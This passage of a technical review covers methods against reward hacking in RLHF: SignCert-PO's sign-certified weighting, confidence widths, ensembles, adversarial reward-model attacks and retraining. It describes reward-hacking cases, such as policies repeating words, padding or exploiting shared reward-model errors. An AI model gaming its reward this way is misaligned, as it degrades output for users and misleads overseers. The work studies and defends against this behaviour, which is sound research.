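On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still over-optimised late in training, IBL and the KL penalty both helped a great deal. IBL did better than the KL penalty for all four models, but if there were 200 test prompts, as in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, each lead would be only about one standard error. On helpfulness prompts, IBL made a small difference and the KL penalty was clearly harmful.

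IBL therefore protects the policy on one kind of prompt without holding it back on the other. The size of this advantage depends on the KL coefficient, which Miao and colleagues tuned by hand. With a smaller coefficient, the KL penalty might have lost less on helpfulness and more on harmlessness. Plotting both margins for several values of each penalty's coefficient would show whether IBL offers a better trade-off throughout.

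Without IBL, InfoRM did not always beat the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, it trailed by 8.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.2 with Llama3-8B. With IBL, it led by 6.8 and 23.3 points, respectively. IBL's lead over InfoRM alone on harmlessness prompts with Llama2-7B shrank to 8.7 points when the training prompts were two-thirds helpfulness and one-third harmlessness, a mix that lowers the risk of hacking.

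These comparisons had no gold reward. GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses and judged the winners, so both tests could miss an exploit that GPT-4 rates highly.

### Good responses far from the SFT model's

Some good responses will be unlike anything the SFT model writes, and Mahalanobis distance does not distinguish them from exploits. Suppose the SFT model's answers have little detail, and the preference data contain 10,000 pairs of another model's answers that differ only in detail. Let μ be (0, 0) and S be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.04. The second entry of h represents detail, and h differs by (0, 1) within every pair. The table compares two responses, with γ = 0.1 and b = λ = 1.

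| Response | Mahalanobis distance | IBL penalty | Width with M_diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more detailed, (0, 2) | 10 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Different in the other entry, (2, 0) | 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

IBL penalises the detailed response five times as much as the other, although thousands of comparisons show how people value detail. It barely penalises the other response, even though the comparisons do not determine its reward. The confidence width is instead larger for that response than for the detailed one. The two measures agree only when the preference data vary in the same directions as the SFT model's responses, as the proof assumes.

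In Miao and colleagues' plots, the policy's sound responses stayed close to the SFT model's. But these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained on ordinary chat prompts, so the good answers may not have needed to change much. A policy that learns to solve problems the SFT model could not solve might move further from the SFT model's responses. Recalculating μ and S during training from responses that people have approved would let it do so with less penalty. Using the policy's own unchecked responses would be risky, because a common exploit would soon count as normal.

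## Weighting updates within a group of responses

The confidence width requires the reward model's training data, which is often unavailable when someone else trained the model. The distance penalty requires a reward model with a bottleneck. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), which uses only the reward head and the embeddings of the responses the policy has just generated.

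SignCert-PO modifies Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The sign of a response's advantage determines whether the update makes that response more or less likely. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often results from advantages with the wrong sign. SignCert-PO therefore calculates how much the reward head would have to change to flip an advantage's sign, and reduces the advantage more when a small change would be enough.

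Random sign errors would probably not cause a collapse in quality. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses training with success-or-failure rewards, some of which are flipped at random. The flips weaken the advantages and lower the final success rate, but the policy still improves on its starting point. Quality would fall only if the errors repeatedly favoured the same kind of response. An error in the reward head can do this, because it affects responses with similar embeddings in the same way.

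### Deriving the radius and the weight

Let ē be the average embedding of the group, and let z = e − ē be the difference between one response's embedding and that average. The response's advantage is then

A = φ'z.

If the head changes from φ to φ + δ, the advantage becomes A + δ'z. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of length ε can alter the advantage by at most ε‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z. It alters it by exactly that much when δ points along z or directly against it. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

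Δ = |A| / ‖z‖.

Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. No change to the head shorter than Δ can reverse the sign.

To turn the radius into a weight, imagine an adversary that may move the head by up to ε, separately for each response. If A is positive, the lowest advantage it can produce is A − ε‖z‖. If A is negative, the adversary raises it to A + ε‖z‖. Since ‖z‖ = |A|/Δ, both results equal

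A · (1 − ε/Δ),

and SignCert-PO uses this value in the policy update instead of A.

In a group of three responses, P, Q and R, with φ = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.15, the average embedding is (1, 1.33) and the average reward is 1.67.

| Response | Embedding | Reward | Advantage | ‖z‖ | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
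| Q | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.47 |
| R | (0, 4) | 2 | 0.33 | 2.85 | 0.117 | −0.28 | −0.09 |

P and R have the same reward, but R's embedding is further from the group's average embedding, so a smaller change to the reward head is enough to reverse the sign of R's advantage (its reward minus the group's average reward).

The formulas are exact for Dr.GRPO. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the head, and Ono and colleagues suggest an approximate radius for GRPO. This approximation seems unnecessary, since dividing by a positive number cannot change the advantage's sign. Only the worst-case advantage loses its simple formula. PPO is harder to adapt because it calculates an advantage for each token, and these can have different signs within one response.

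### Negative weights

A weight is negative whenever the radius is smaller than ε. The update then reverses the direction of the original advantage, so "down-weighting" only partly describes the method. In the example, the update lowers R's probability even though R scores above average.

Probabilities sum to one, so lowering the probability of some responses raises that of others. If P, Q and R were the only possible responses and equally likely, R would still gain a little, because Q loses more. But a language model can write so many responses that each one has a tiny probability, and the probability R loses goes mostly to responses outside the group.

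A response can get a negative weight even when the original sign of its advantage is probably right. Suppose that the errors in the head's weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. The probability that the true advantage has the same sign as the estimate is then the normal cumulative probability of Δ/0.15, which is 91% for P and 78% for R. A different standard deviation would change these figures but never bring them below 50%. Reversing R's advantage is therefore a strong form of pessimism, which can be justified only if the policy has searched for responses whose errors are positive.

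The formula also reverses the sign of advantages near zero. With ‖z‖ = 2 and ε = 0.15, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.29, and an advantage of −0.01 becomes 0.29. Two nearly identical responses, one just above the group's average and one just below, would therefore receive substantial updates in opposite directions. Setting negative weights to zero would remove this jump but make the updates less pessimistic.

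Choosing ε directly would be hard because its meaning depends on the size of the head's weights, so Ono and colleagues set it to a quantile q of all the radii in the batch. In the example, 0.15 is the 0.2 quantile of the three radii, with linear interpolation. Doubling φ would double all rewards, radii and ε, and the update weights would stay the same.

The quantile also fixes the share of responses that receive a negative weight. With q = 0.4, that is about 40% of the batch at every step, however reliable the reward model is. Because the radii come from the whole batch, the negative weights may be spread unevenly over prompts, and could fall on all of one prompt's responses and none of another's.

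Pan and colleagues' method shrinks the advantages of uncertain responses using weights between zero and one. If every response in a group is equally uncertain, the method reduces to ordinary GRPO. SignCert-PO instead subtracts ε‖z‖ from the size of each advantage, so among responses with equal ‖z‖, smaller advantages shrink proportionally more or change sign.

### What the radius measures

An inner product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Since A = φ'z, the radius can also be written as

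Δ = ‖φ‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the head and z. The closer θ is to 90°, the smaller the radius. In the example, θ is 117° for Q, 80° for P and 84° for R. The distance from the group's average has no influence on its own. A response twice as far out in the same direction has twice the advantage and the same radius.

Ono and colleagues expect hacked responses to have small radii because they are outliers, with a large ‖z‖. This holds only if the reward has grown less than ‖z‖. An exploit that moves the embedding straight along φ has the largest possible radius, even if the preference data contained nothing like it.

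The method also has trouble singling out one exploit in a group of similar responses. Consider again the group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and a mistaken 5, and suppose that the three sound responses have the same embedding. The exploit's advantage is 3 and each of the others' is −1, so the exploit's is three times as large in magnitude. The exploit is also three times as far from the average embedding, so all four responses have the same radius and therefore the same weight. SignCert-PO can shrink or reverse the update for the whole group, but it can't give the exploit a lower weight than the other responses.

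In a small experiment by Ono and colleagues, the method works as intended. A policy chooses among eight options, each with a six-entry embedding. The proxy and the true head both give the first three entries a weight of 1, but the proxy gives the last three a weight of 0.4, while the true head gives them −0.1. Two of the options use only these last three entries, and the proxy gives them the highest advantages. Dr.GRPO ends up choosing them and the true reward collapses, while SignCert-PO gives them little weight and reaches a much better true reward.

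The result depends on the proxy's small weights for the misleading entries. For an embedding of length one, the first three entries can contribute up to 1.73 to the reward, but the others can contribute only 0.69, so the exploits needed embeddings far from the average to score highly. If the proxy had given the misleading entries a weight of 2, an exploit could have scored highly with an embedding close to the average, and its radius could have been large.

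### The ball and the ellipsoid

SignCert-PO allows the head to move equally far in every direction, so the possible heads form a ball. The data matrix gives an ellipsoid instead, which is wide only where the comparisons leave the head undetermined. With the Hessian H from the Laplace approximation, the radius becomes

Δ_H = |A| / √( z'H⁻¹z ),

which is the advantage divided by its own standard deviation. The table shows the radii of P, Q and R for the ball and for two different sets of training data. Only the ratios within a column matter, since ε is a quantile.

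| Response | Ball | H with entries 1 and 100 | H with entries 100 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

If the comparisons determine the second weight well, R is almost as reliable as P, and Q's negative advantage is almost certain. If they determine the first weight well, R's radius is half of P's. The ball gives the same result in both cases because it contains no information about the data. It matches the ellipsoid only when the data constrain every direction equally.

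The ball also depends on the scale of each entry of the embedding. Dividing the second entry by four and multiplying its weight by four changes the radii of P, Q and R to 0.32, 2.0 and 0.28, even though the rewards and the reward model's reliability stay the same. An ellipsoid would adapt to the new scale, except for the part that comes from λ.

When a reward model's training data is public, there is little reason in principle to prefer the ball. Computing H takes one pass over the comparisons, and the rest of SignCert-PO could stay the same. When the data is not public, the ball may be the only practical option.

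### Separate adversaries and a shared one

Ono and colleagues argue that letting the adversary choose one head for all responses, as AdvPO does, gives a penalty that does not depend on the individual response. They derive this for a ball around the trained head. The lowest average reward that one head in the ball can give the policy is

E[φ'e] − ε‖m‖, with m = E[e],

where the averages are over the policy's responses. The penalty ε‖m‖ is indeed a single number for the whole policy. But training uses its gradient, and

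∇‖m‖ = E[ (m'e/‖m‖) · ∇log π(y|x) ].

Subtracting ε·m'e/‖m‖ from each response's reward would give this gradient. The term m'e/‖m‖ is the projection of the response's embedding onto the direction of m, and it differs between responses. The equations for Ono and colleagues' eight-option experiment contain the same projection.

If the policy gives P, Q and R equally often, m is (1, 1.33) and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). With ε = 0.15, the two methods compare as follows.

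| Response | Shared penalty | Adjusted reward | Advantage, shared adversary | Advantage, SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.18 | 1.82 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Q | 0.09 | 0.91 | −0.51 | −0.47 |
| R | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.10 | −0.09 |

The shared adversary penalises R more than twice as much as P, so the criticism is wrong as stated.

A weaker version of that claim is correct. The shared penalty depends on how far a response lies along one direction, which may have little to do with that response's own reliability. Suppose the policy writes a response at (4, −3), but too rarely to affect m, and its reward of 2.5 is the highest of all. Its projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is zero, so it receives no penalty, although a head within the ball could lower its reward by 0.75. AdvPO uses the data matrix to choose the direction, but it also uses only one at a time. In the eight-option experiment, a shared adversary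 reduced reward hacking only partly, even with the best of 20 penalty strengths.

Separate adversaries have the opposite weakness, because their heads can contradict one another. P's worst-case head, (0.91, 0.62), scores R above P, while R's worst-case head, (1.05, 0.36), scores P above R. SignCert-PO lowers both advantages as if both heads were correct at once. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method is more conservative than one with a shared adversary, and leave a shared version for groups to future work.

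They also argue against applying a shared adversary to the sum of the group's advantages, because that sum is zero for every possible head and the adversary cannot reduce it. This rules out one way of combining pessimism with GRPO, but it does not affect AdvPO, which minimises the policy's average reward relative to reference responses.

### Results with Pythia 1B

Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm with policies from two language model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. For each prompt, the SFT model wrote two responses and a gold model chose between them. The researchers used these labels to train a proxy reward model of the same size as the policy. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller policies, Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the gold model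 prefers the policy's response to a reference response, which for TL;DR is a human-written summary.

The comparison included Dr.GRPO, AdvPO, an ensemble, and Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which keeps the policy from moving to responses the starting policy would rarely write. The ensemble's reward was the mean of three reward models' scores minus a multiple of their standard deviation. As in Zhang and colleagues' work, each of the three models was smaller than the single proxy, so that their combined size about matched the proxy's.

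The table gives the TL;DR results for Pythia 1B after 2,000 training steps, with standard deviations over three seeds. Each seed had its own SFT model, preference data, proxy and policy. Gemma-3-27B, which was not used for training or labelling, served as a second judge. The timings are averages over three runs on eight GPUs.

| Method | Win rate, gold model (%) | Win rate, Gemma (%) | Seconds per step, Pythia 1B | Seconds per step, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
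|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 13.3 ± 3.5 | 7.54 | 10.67 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 3.5 ± 2.0 | 7.48 | 10.76 |
| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2 | 21.9 ± 1.8 | 9.92 | 13.37 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 25.1 ± 3.8 | 10.93 | 16.32 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 43.7 ± 1.2 | 7.47 | 10.78 |

SignCert-PO clearly performs best, and both judges rank the methods in the same order. It adds no measurable time, because the reward model computes the embeddings anyway. AdvPO took 45% longer per step than Dr.GRPO with Pythia and 53% longer with Qwen2.5. AdvPO's calculations need very few multiplications, so much of the extra time probably comes from the implementation. Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO or BSPO and wrote their own versions.

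The ensemble performed surprisingly poorly. Using three full-size reward models instead of smaller ones did not help, and the win rate was 5.9%. In one published example, the ensemble's policy repeats the word "help" over and over, and the gold model scores this summary −16.6, against −0.4 for the reference. The three reward models may all have overrated such text, in which case the penalty would not detect it. The penalty may also have been too weak. The researchers report the range of settings they tried for Dr.GRPO, BSPO and AdvPO, but none for the strength of the ensemble's penalty.

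Most of SignCert-PO's improvement doesn't come from the embeddings. Ono and colleagues tested a version that replaces ‖z‖ with the length of the head, which is the same for every response, so the weights depend only on the size of the advantage. This version reached 54.3%, a gain of 33 points over Dr.GRPO, compared with 39 for SignCert-PO. The remaining 5.7 points are about three standard errors, but each method was run with only three seeds. In SignCert-PO, the size of the advantage also differed much more between high-weight and low-weight responses than ‖z‖ did.

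A response's advantage does not measure how well the training data support its reward. The simpler version may therefore help in another way, for example by making the updates smaller, so that the policy moves away from the SFT model more slowly. Running Dr.GRPO with a lower learning rate would test this explanation.

### Early stopping and the KL sweep

Dr.GRPO finished at 21.0% because its win rate collapsed late in training. It had peaked at 55.8% ± 2.0, so stopping there would have closed most of the gap with SignCert-PO, which peaked at 62.1% ± 0.7 and finished at 60.0%. Dr.GRPO's peak is also above AdvPO's final 47.0%, though AdvPO may also have peaked above its own final win rate. Final win rates mainly reflect how well a method prevents collapse, and preventing it is valuable when nobody can tell where the peak is. They are less informative about how good a policy the method can find.

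Direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, finished at 49.2% and peaked at 52.3%. Retraining the reward model during policy training was about as effective as using SignCert-PO. With retraining after every 100,000 responses, Dr.GRPO reached 57.6% and SignCert-PO 62.3%, with one seed each.

Ono and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for Dr.GRPO with the two smaller models. They chose 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and used the same coefficients for SignCert-PO. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, larger coefficients kept the policy closer to the SFT model but also limited its improvement, and no coefficient gave Dr.GRPO as high a peak gold reward as SignCert-PO's. With a coefficient of 0.01, Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and then fell, while SignCert-PO reached a similar or better gold reward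 at a much smaller divergence.

Ono and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, whereas SignCert-PO controls the directions it moves in. Consistent with this, the proxy agreed with the gold model on about 60% of pairs of the policy's own responses during SignCert-PO training, but agreement fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO. The proxy was also more accurate under SignCert-PO when the two policies had the same KL divergence. This is better evidence than the first comparison, because moving more slowly would also keep the proxy more accurate.

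### Results with other models

The order of the methods changed with Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR. BSPO led with 78.3%, followed by Dr.GRPO with 66.9%, SignCert-PO with 66.0% and AdvPO with 58.1%. AdvPO trailed Dr.GRPO by nearly 9 points, after beating it by 26 with Pythia 1B. Dr.GRPO had not collapsed in this setting, so a pessimistic method had less to gain and could still limit the policy's improvement.

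Larger proxies also reduced the advantage of SignCert-PO. The proxy for Pythia 2.8B lost accuracy much more slowly than the one for Pythia 1B. With a Pythia 6.9B policy and a 1B proxy, the win rate was 89.0% for SignCert-PO and 87.3% for Dr.GRPO, each with one seed. The SFT model's win rate was 46.4%, so ordinary training with Dr.GRPO accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

SignCert-PO's policy produced the response with the highest gold reward for 210 of 512 prompts (41%) on AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5 1.5B, and for 326 of 512 (64%) on TL;DR with Pythia 1B. When an AlpacaFarm prompt asked for the seven most iconic places in Colorado, SignCert-PO's policy gave a plain list, which scored 8.6. Dr.GRPO's policy added several sentences about natural beauty and tourism, and its response scored −9.1. BSPO's policy mostly repeated "Denver", and its response scored −28.5.

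Several comparisons with larger models use a single seed. On TL;DR, only the results for Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B use three seeds for every method. The AlpacaFarm results use three seeds for Dr.GRPO, SignCert-PO and AdvPO, but one for the ensemble and BSPO.

### Choosing the quantile without a gold model

For every method, Ono and colleagues selected the settings with the highest gold-model win rate on the evaluation prompts. Real training has no gold model, and choosing settings on the same prompts used to measure the final result makes every method look somewhat better than it is. SignCert-PO's results depend heavily on the settings, and the table shows its TL;DR win rates, in percent, for six values of the quantile q. The preference data contained between 1 and 20 pairs for each of about 116,000 prompts.

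| Policy and pairs per prompt | Dr.GRPO | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 1 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 30.1 | 42.8 | 49.8 | 60.0 | 53.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 5 | 63.3 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 66.4 | 49.6 |
| Pythia 1B, 10 | 55.3 | 66.8 | 73.4 | 70.1 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 67.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 20 | 64.1 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 43.0 | 49.2 |
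| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 1 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 5 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 94.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 10 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 20 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 96.9 | 94.9 |

With one pair per prompt, the best quantile q is 0.4 for Pythia and 0.1 for Qwen2.5. Pythia collapses at 0.1, just as it does with Dr.GRPO. Qwen2.5 would score almost 7 points lower with Pythia's best value than with Dr.GRPO.

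The first version of the paper says that SignCert-PO does not hurt performance when the reward model is already reliable. For Qwen2.5 with five or more pairs per prompt, most of the differences are small. But with 20 pairs per prompt, Pythia did 8 to 21 points worse with SignCert-PO than with Dr.GRPO at every quantile. The researchers observed overfitting in proxies trained on this much data, so these reward models may not be reliable. The results with more than one pair per prompt also appear to come from single runs, and the uneven results for Pythia suggest that chance plays a large part.

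Collecting more comparisons had a larger effect than changing the training method. Going from one pair per prompt to five raised Dr.GRPO's win rate from 21.0% to 63.3% with Pythia and from 66.9% to 94.5% with Qwen2.5. SignCert-PO is most useful when more comparisons are too expensive to collect, but its quantile is also hardest to choose in that case.

The proxy's accuracy is a poor guide to choosing q. Measuring it requires a gold model or fresh human labels, and choosing q to maximise it would lead to too much caution. With one pair per prompt, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average accuracy for Qwen2.5 from 67.1% to 71.7%, but the win rate fell from 66.0% to 53.6%. Human comparisons of a few hundred responses from each candidate policy would measure quality directly. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. That is precise enough to detect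 the collapse with Pythia at q = 0.1, but not to choose between 0.1 and 0.2 for Qwen2.5.

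## Recognising errors the estimate misses

The confidence width measures only the error that comes from training the reward head on a limited number of comparisons. A response can have a small width and still be badly overrated. Annotators may have consistently preferred the wrong kind of response, the encoder may give a bad response the embedding of a good one, or every model trained on the same data may make the same mistake. Subtracting the width does little to correct such errors, and it can lead the policy to exploit mainly these.

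### Biased labels in well-covered directions

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that annotators may unconsciously take length as a sign of quality. A reward model trained on their choices then rewards length. Collecting more comparisons averages out random labelling mistakes, but not a consistent preference for longer answers. The derivation of the confidence region assumes that the labels follow the true head φ* apart from random noise. If the annotators are biased, the region shrinks around the head that best explains their choices instead of φ*.

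In the two-dimensional example, M is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, φ is (1, 1) and b is 1. Suppose the first entry of a response's embedding is its length and the second is zero. Each extra unit of length adds 1 to the reward and 1/√100 = 0.1 to the width, so the penalised reward rises by 0.9. If length does not affect quality, a policy that makes its answers ten units longer gains 9 points of penalised reward without improving them. If the first entry of M were 10,000 instead of 100, it would gain 9.9. AdvPO has the same weakness, because every head in the confidence region has a first weight of at least 0.9.

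Raising b is a poor remedy. It would have to exceed 10 to stop the policy from exploiting length, but any b above 2 already blocks improvements along the poorly covered second direction.

Some of the effect of length reflects real preference rather than bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users ask for them. The data matrix contains no labels, and the existing labels mix this preference with bias, so neither can separate the two. Separating them requires new judgements, such as comparisons between a concise answer and a padded one with the same content.

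### Errors in the encoder

The reward depends on a response only through its embedding. Suppose a correct answer and one with an invented fact both have the embedding (2, 0). Both score 2 with a width of 0.2, and any other head would also give them equal rewards. If the false answer should score −1, its error is 3, or 15 times the width. Such errors belong to the encoder term in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. The width leaves this term out, and Eisenstein and colleagues criticise the method for that.

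Ono and colleagues examine what the restriction to the head leaves out. Their radius is the smallest change in the weights that can reverse the sign of an advantage A = φ'z, where z is the response's embedding minus the group's average. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the encoder's weights. The gradient of A with respect to the head is z, and with respect to the encoder's weights it is J'φ, so for all the weights together

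‖∇A‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖J'φ‖².

To first order, the smallest change in all the weights that brings A to zero has length |A|/‖∇A‖. If only the head can change, the length is |A|/‖z‖. Since ‖∇A‖ is at least ‖z‖,

Δ_whole = |A|/‖∇A‖ ≤ |A|/‖z‖ = Δ_head.

The head-only radius is therefore never smaller than the first-order radius for the whole model, and can make a sign look more secure than it is.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that the two radii rank responses in the same order, as Ono and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two responses could each have an advantage of 1, with ‖z‖ = 2 and ‖J'φ‖ = 0 for the first and ‖z‖ = 1 and ‖J'φ‖ = 3 for the second. The head-only radii are then 0.5 and 1, so the second response looks twice as secure. But the whole-model radii are 0.5 and 0.32, so the second is less secure than the first.

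Ono and colleagues therefore checked the order on real responses, using eight responses from the Pythia 1B SFT model to each of 500 TL;DR prompts. In each of ten trials, they added random noise to all of the reward model's weights, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the weights' typical size. They then measured how often each advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation between that frequency and the head-only radius was 0.72. When they instead added noise to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the bottom of the network, the correlation was 0.67. The whole-model correlation stayed stable at checkpoints from policy training.

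The head-only radius predicts fairly well which advantages keep their sign under random changes to the encoder. Some of this is almost automatic, because the radius is proportional to the advantage and a large advantage is hard to reverse with any kind of noise. Comparing this correlation with the one for the size of the advantage alone would show how much the embeddings add.

A bigger limitation is that real encoder errors are not random noise. An encoder that consistently embeds invented facts as if they were true would do well in this test, because small changes to its weights wouldn't remove the error. Ono and colleagues also found that the proxy and the gold model agreed more often on an advantage's sign when its radius was larger. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from the SFT model's responses, before RL could have led a policy to exploit the proxy's errors. Since the radius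 doesn't use the data matrix, none of these results validates the confidence width.

### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble of complete reward models covers some of the encoder's uncertainty, but only where its members differ. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five reward hacks that persisted even when the five members came from separate pretraining runs:

- Assistants trained for helpfulness put about half of their answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
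- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much text from the posts.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

Policies trained on single ensemble members mostly developed the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can move far from the training data, to responses where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout fails similarly, since it doesn't account for distance from that data.

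The confidence width grows with distance, so it could catch some errors that ensembles miss. It probably wouldn't catch the reward models' preference for lists. Annotators had no such preference overall, as lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The helpfulness reward models were trained on about 22,000 comparisons. If 8% of responses were lists, independently of one another, then about 15% of pairs, or 3,200, contained exactly one list. If one entry of the embedding were 1 for lists and 0 otherwise, these pairs would reduce the width for switching to a list to only about 0.02b under M_diff.

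Adding models to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a common bias leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward. If a response is worth 0 and five models score it 2.9, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1, their average is off by 3, but the standard deviation is only 0.09.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) deliberately searched for overrated responses. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that one reward model scores above the SFT average and a second scores very low. They attacked three of the best reward models of the time and asked people to compare the resulting responses with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if people preferred the response that the reward model scored lower. The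 success rate was 100% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The first model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty identifies bad responses, using a gold model and two proxies trained with different random seeds. The correlation between uncertainty and gold reward was −0.05 among the SFT model's responses and −0.70 among the adversarial responses. They conclude that uncertainty is informative when it is high, but that penalising it throughout policy training may mostly add noise.

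Uncertainty should predict the size of an error, not the quality of a response, so a correlation near zero on ordinary responses needn't be a fault. The −0.70 correlation may overstate how well the estimate works. Just before reporting this test, Bukharin and colleagues redefine uncertainty as the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's, and they tried multiples of 8, 10 and 12. If the test uses that definition, a high value may mainly mean that the second model scores the response low. Adv-RM also can't find errors that both models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

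### How a penalty redirects the policy

A policy trained on r − U does best with responses that the reward model overrates by much more than U. Suppose a sound response has a reward of 0 and no uncertainty. Three exploits are equally good, but the reward model overrates each by 3 points. If the SFT model gives all four responses the same probability and β is 0.5, the optimal policy gives the exploits the following weights relative to the sound response.

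| Width of the exploit | Weight without penalty | Penalised reward | Weight with penalty | Share of exploits with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 403 | −1 | 0.14 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 403 | 2 | 55 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 2.9 | 330 | 86% |

The penalty cuts the exploits' total weight by about two-thirds, but most of the remaining weight is on the exploit that the estimate misses. The policy's average width is low even though it exploits the reward model heavily. An estimate that the policy trains against is therefore a poor way to detect exploitation, and monitoring needs a separate measure.

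In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed a similar shift when they penalised length instead of uncertainty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so measuring only that would have missed the problem.

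Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a penalty that removes a bias from a penalty that replaces it with a different bias, even if the true rewards of those responses are known. They recommend measuring several features of the trained policy's responses, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The same reasoning applies to an uncertainty penalty.

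### Signs during training

In all three cases the proxy reward rises while the width stays small, so these two curves can't reveal the problem. Other checks can detect it and, taken together, suggest where an error comes from.

| Source of the error | Second reward model, pretrained separately, same labels | New labels from the same annotators | Careful checks, with facts verified and length held equal |
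|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Agrees with the first | Agree with the reward model | Reveal the error |
| One model's encoder | Often disagrees | Reveal the error | Reveal the error |
| Shared by the models but not the annotators | Agrees with the first | Reveal the error | Reveal the error |

People can't check every response, so they should concentrate on those with high rewards and small widths, where a penalised policy's exploits are likely to be. Simple statistics help them decide what to look for. Eisenstein and colleagues found their five hacks by tracking features such as length and the share of lists, and comparing them with the preference data. A feature that moves far outside its usual range gives annotators something specific to judge, though it doesn't prove there is an error.

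### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's current outputs, then retrain the reward model on the new labels. This can correct errors in the encoder as well as the head, including errors that all the models share. It doesn't correct the annotators' biases, which require better instructions or different annotators.

New labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. Each comparison's weight is

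π(y_c|x) π(y_r|x) / ( π_SFT(y_c|x) π_SFT(y_r|x) ),

where π is the current policy, so responses that the policy still tends to write count for more. This is the retraining that Ono and colleagues combined with SignCert-PO. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, retraining after every 100,000 responses raised the win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

Much of that gain may not come from the reweighting. After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raise the weights to the power of 0.001 to reduce their variance. This turns a ratio of e^100 into about 1.1, so the comparisons count almost equally. Reweighting also cannot add information about responses unlike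 any in the old data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better results than with a fixed reward model.

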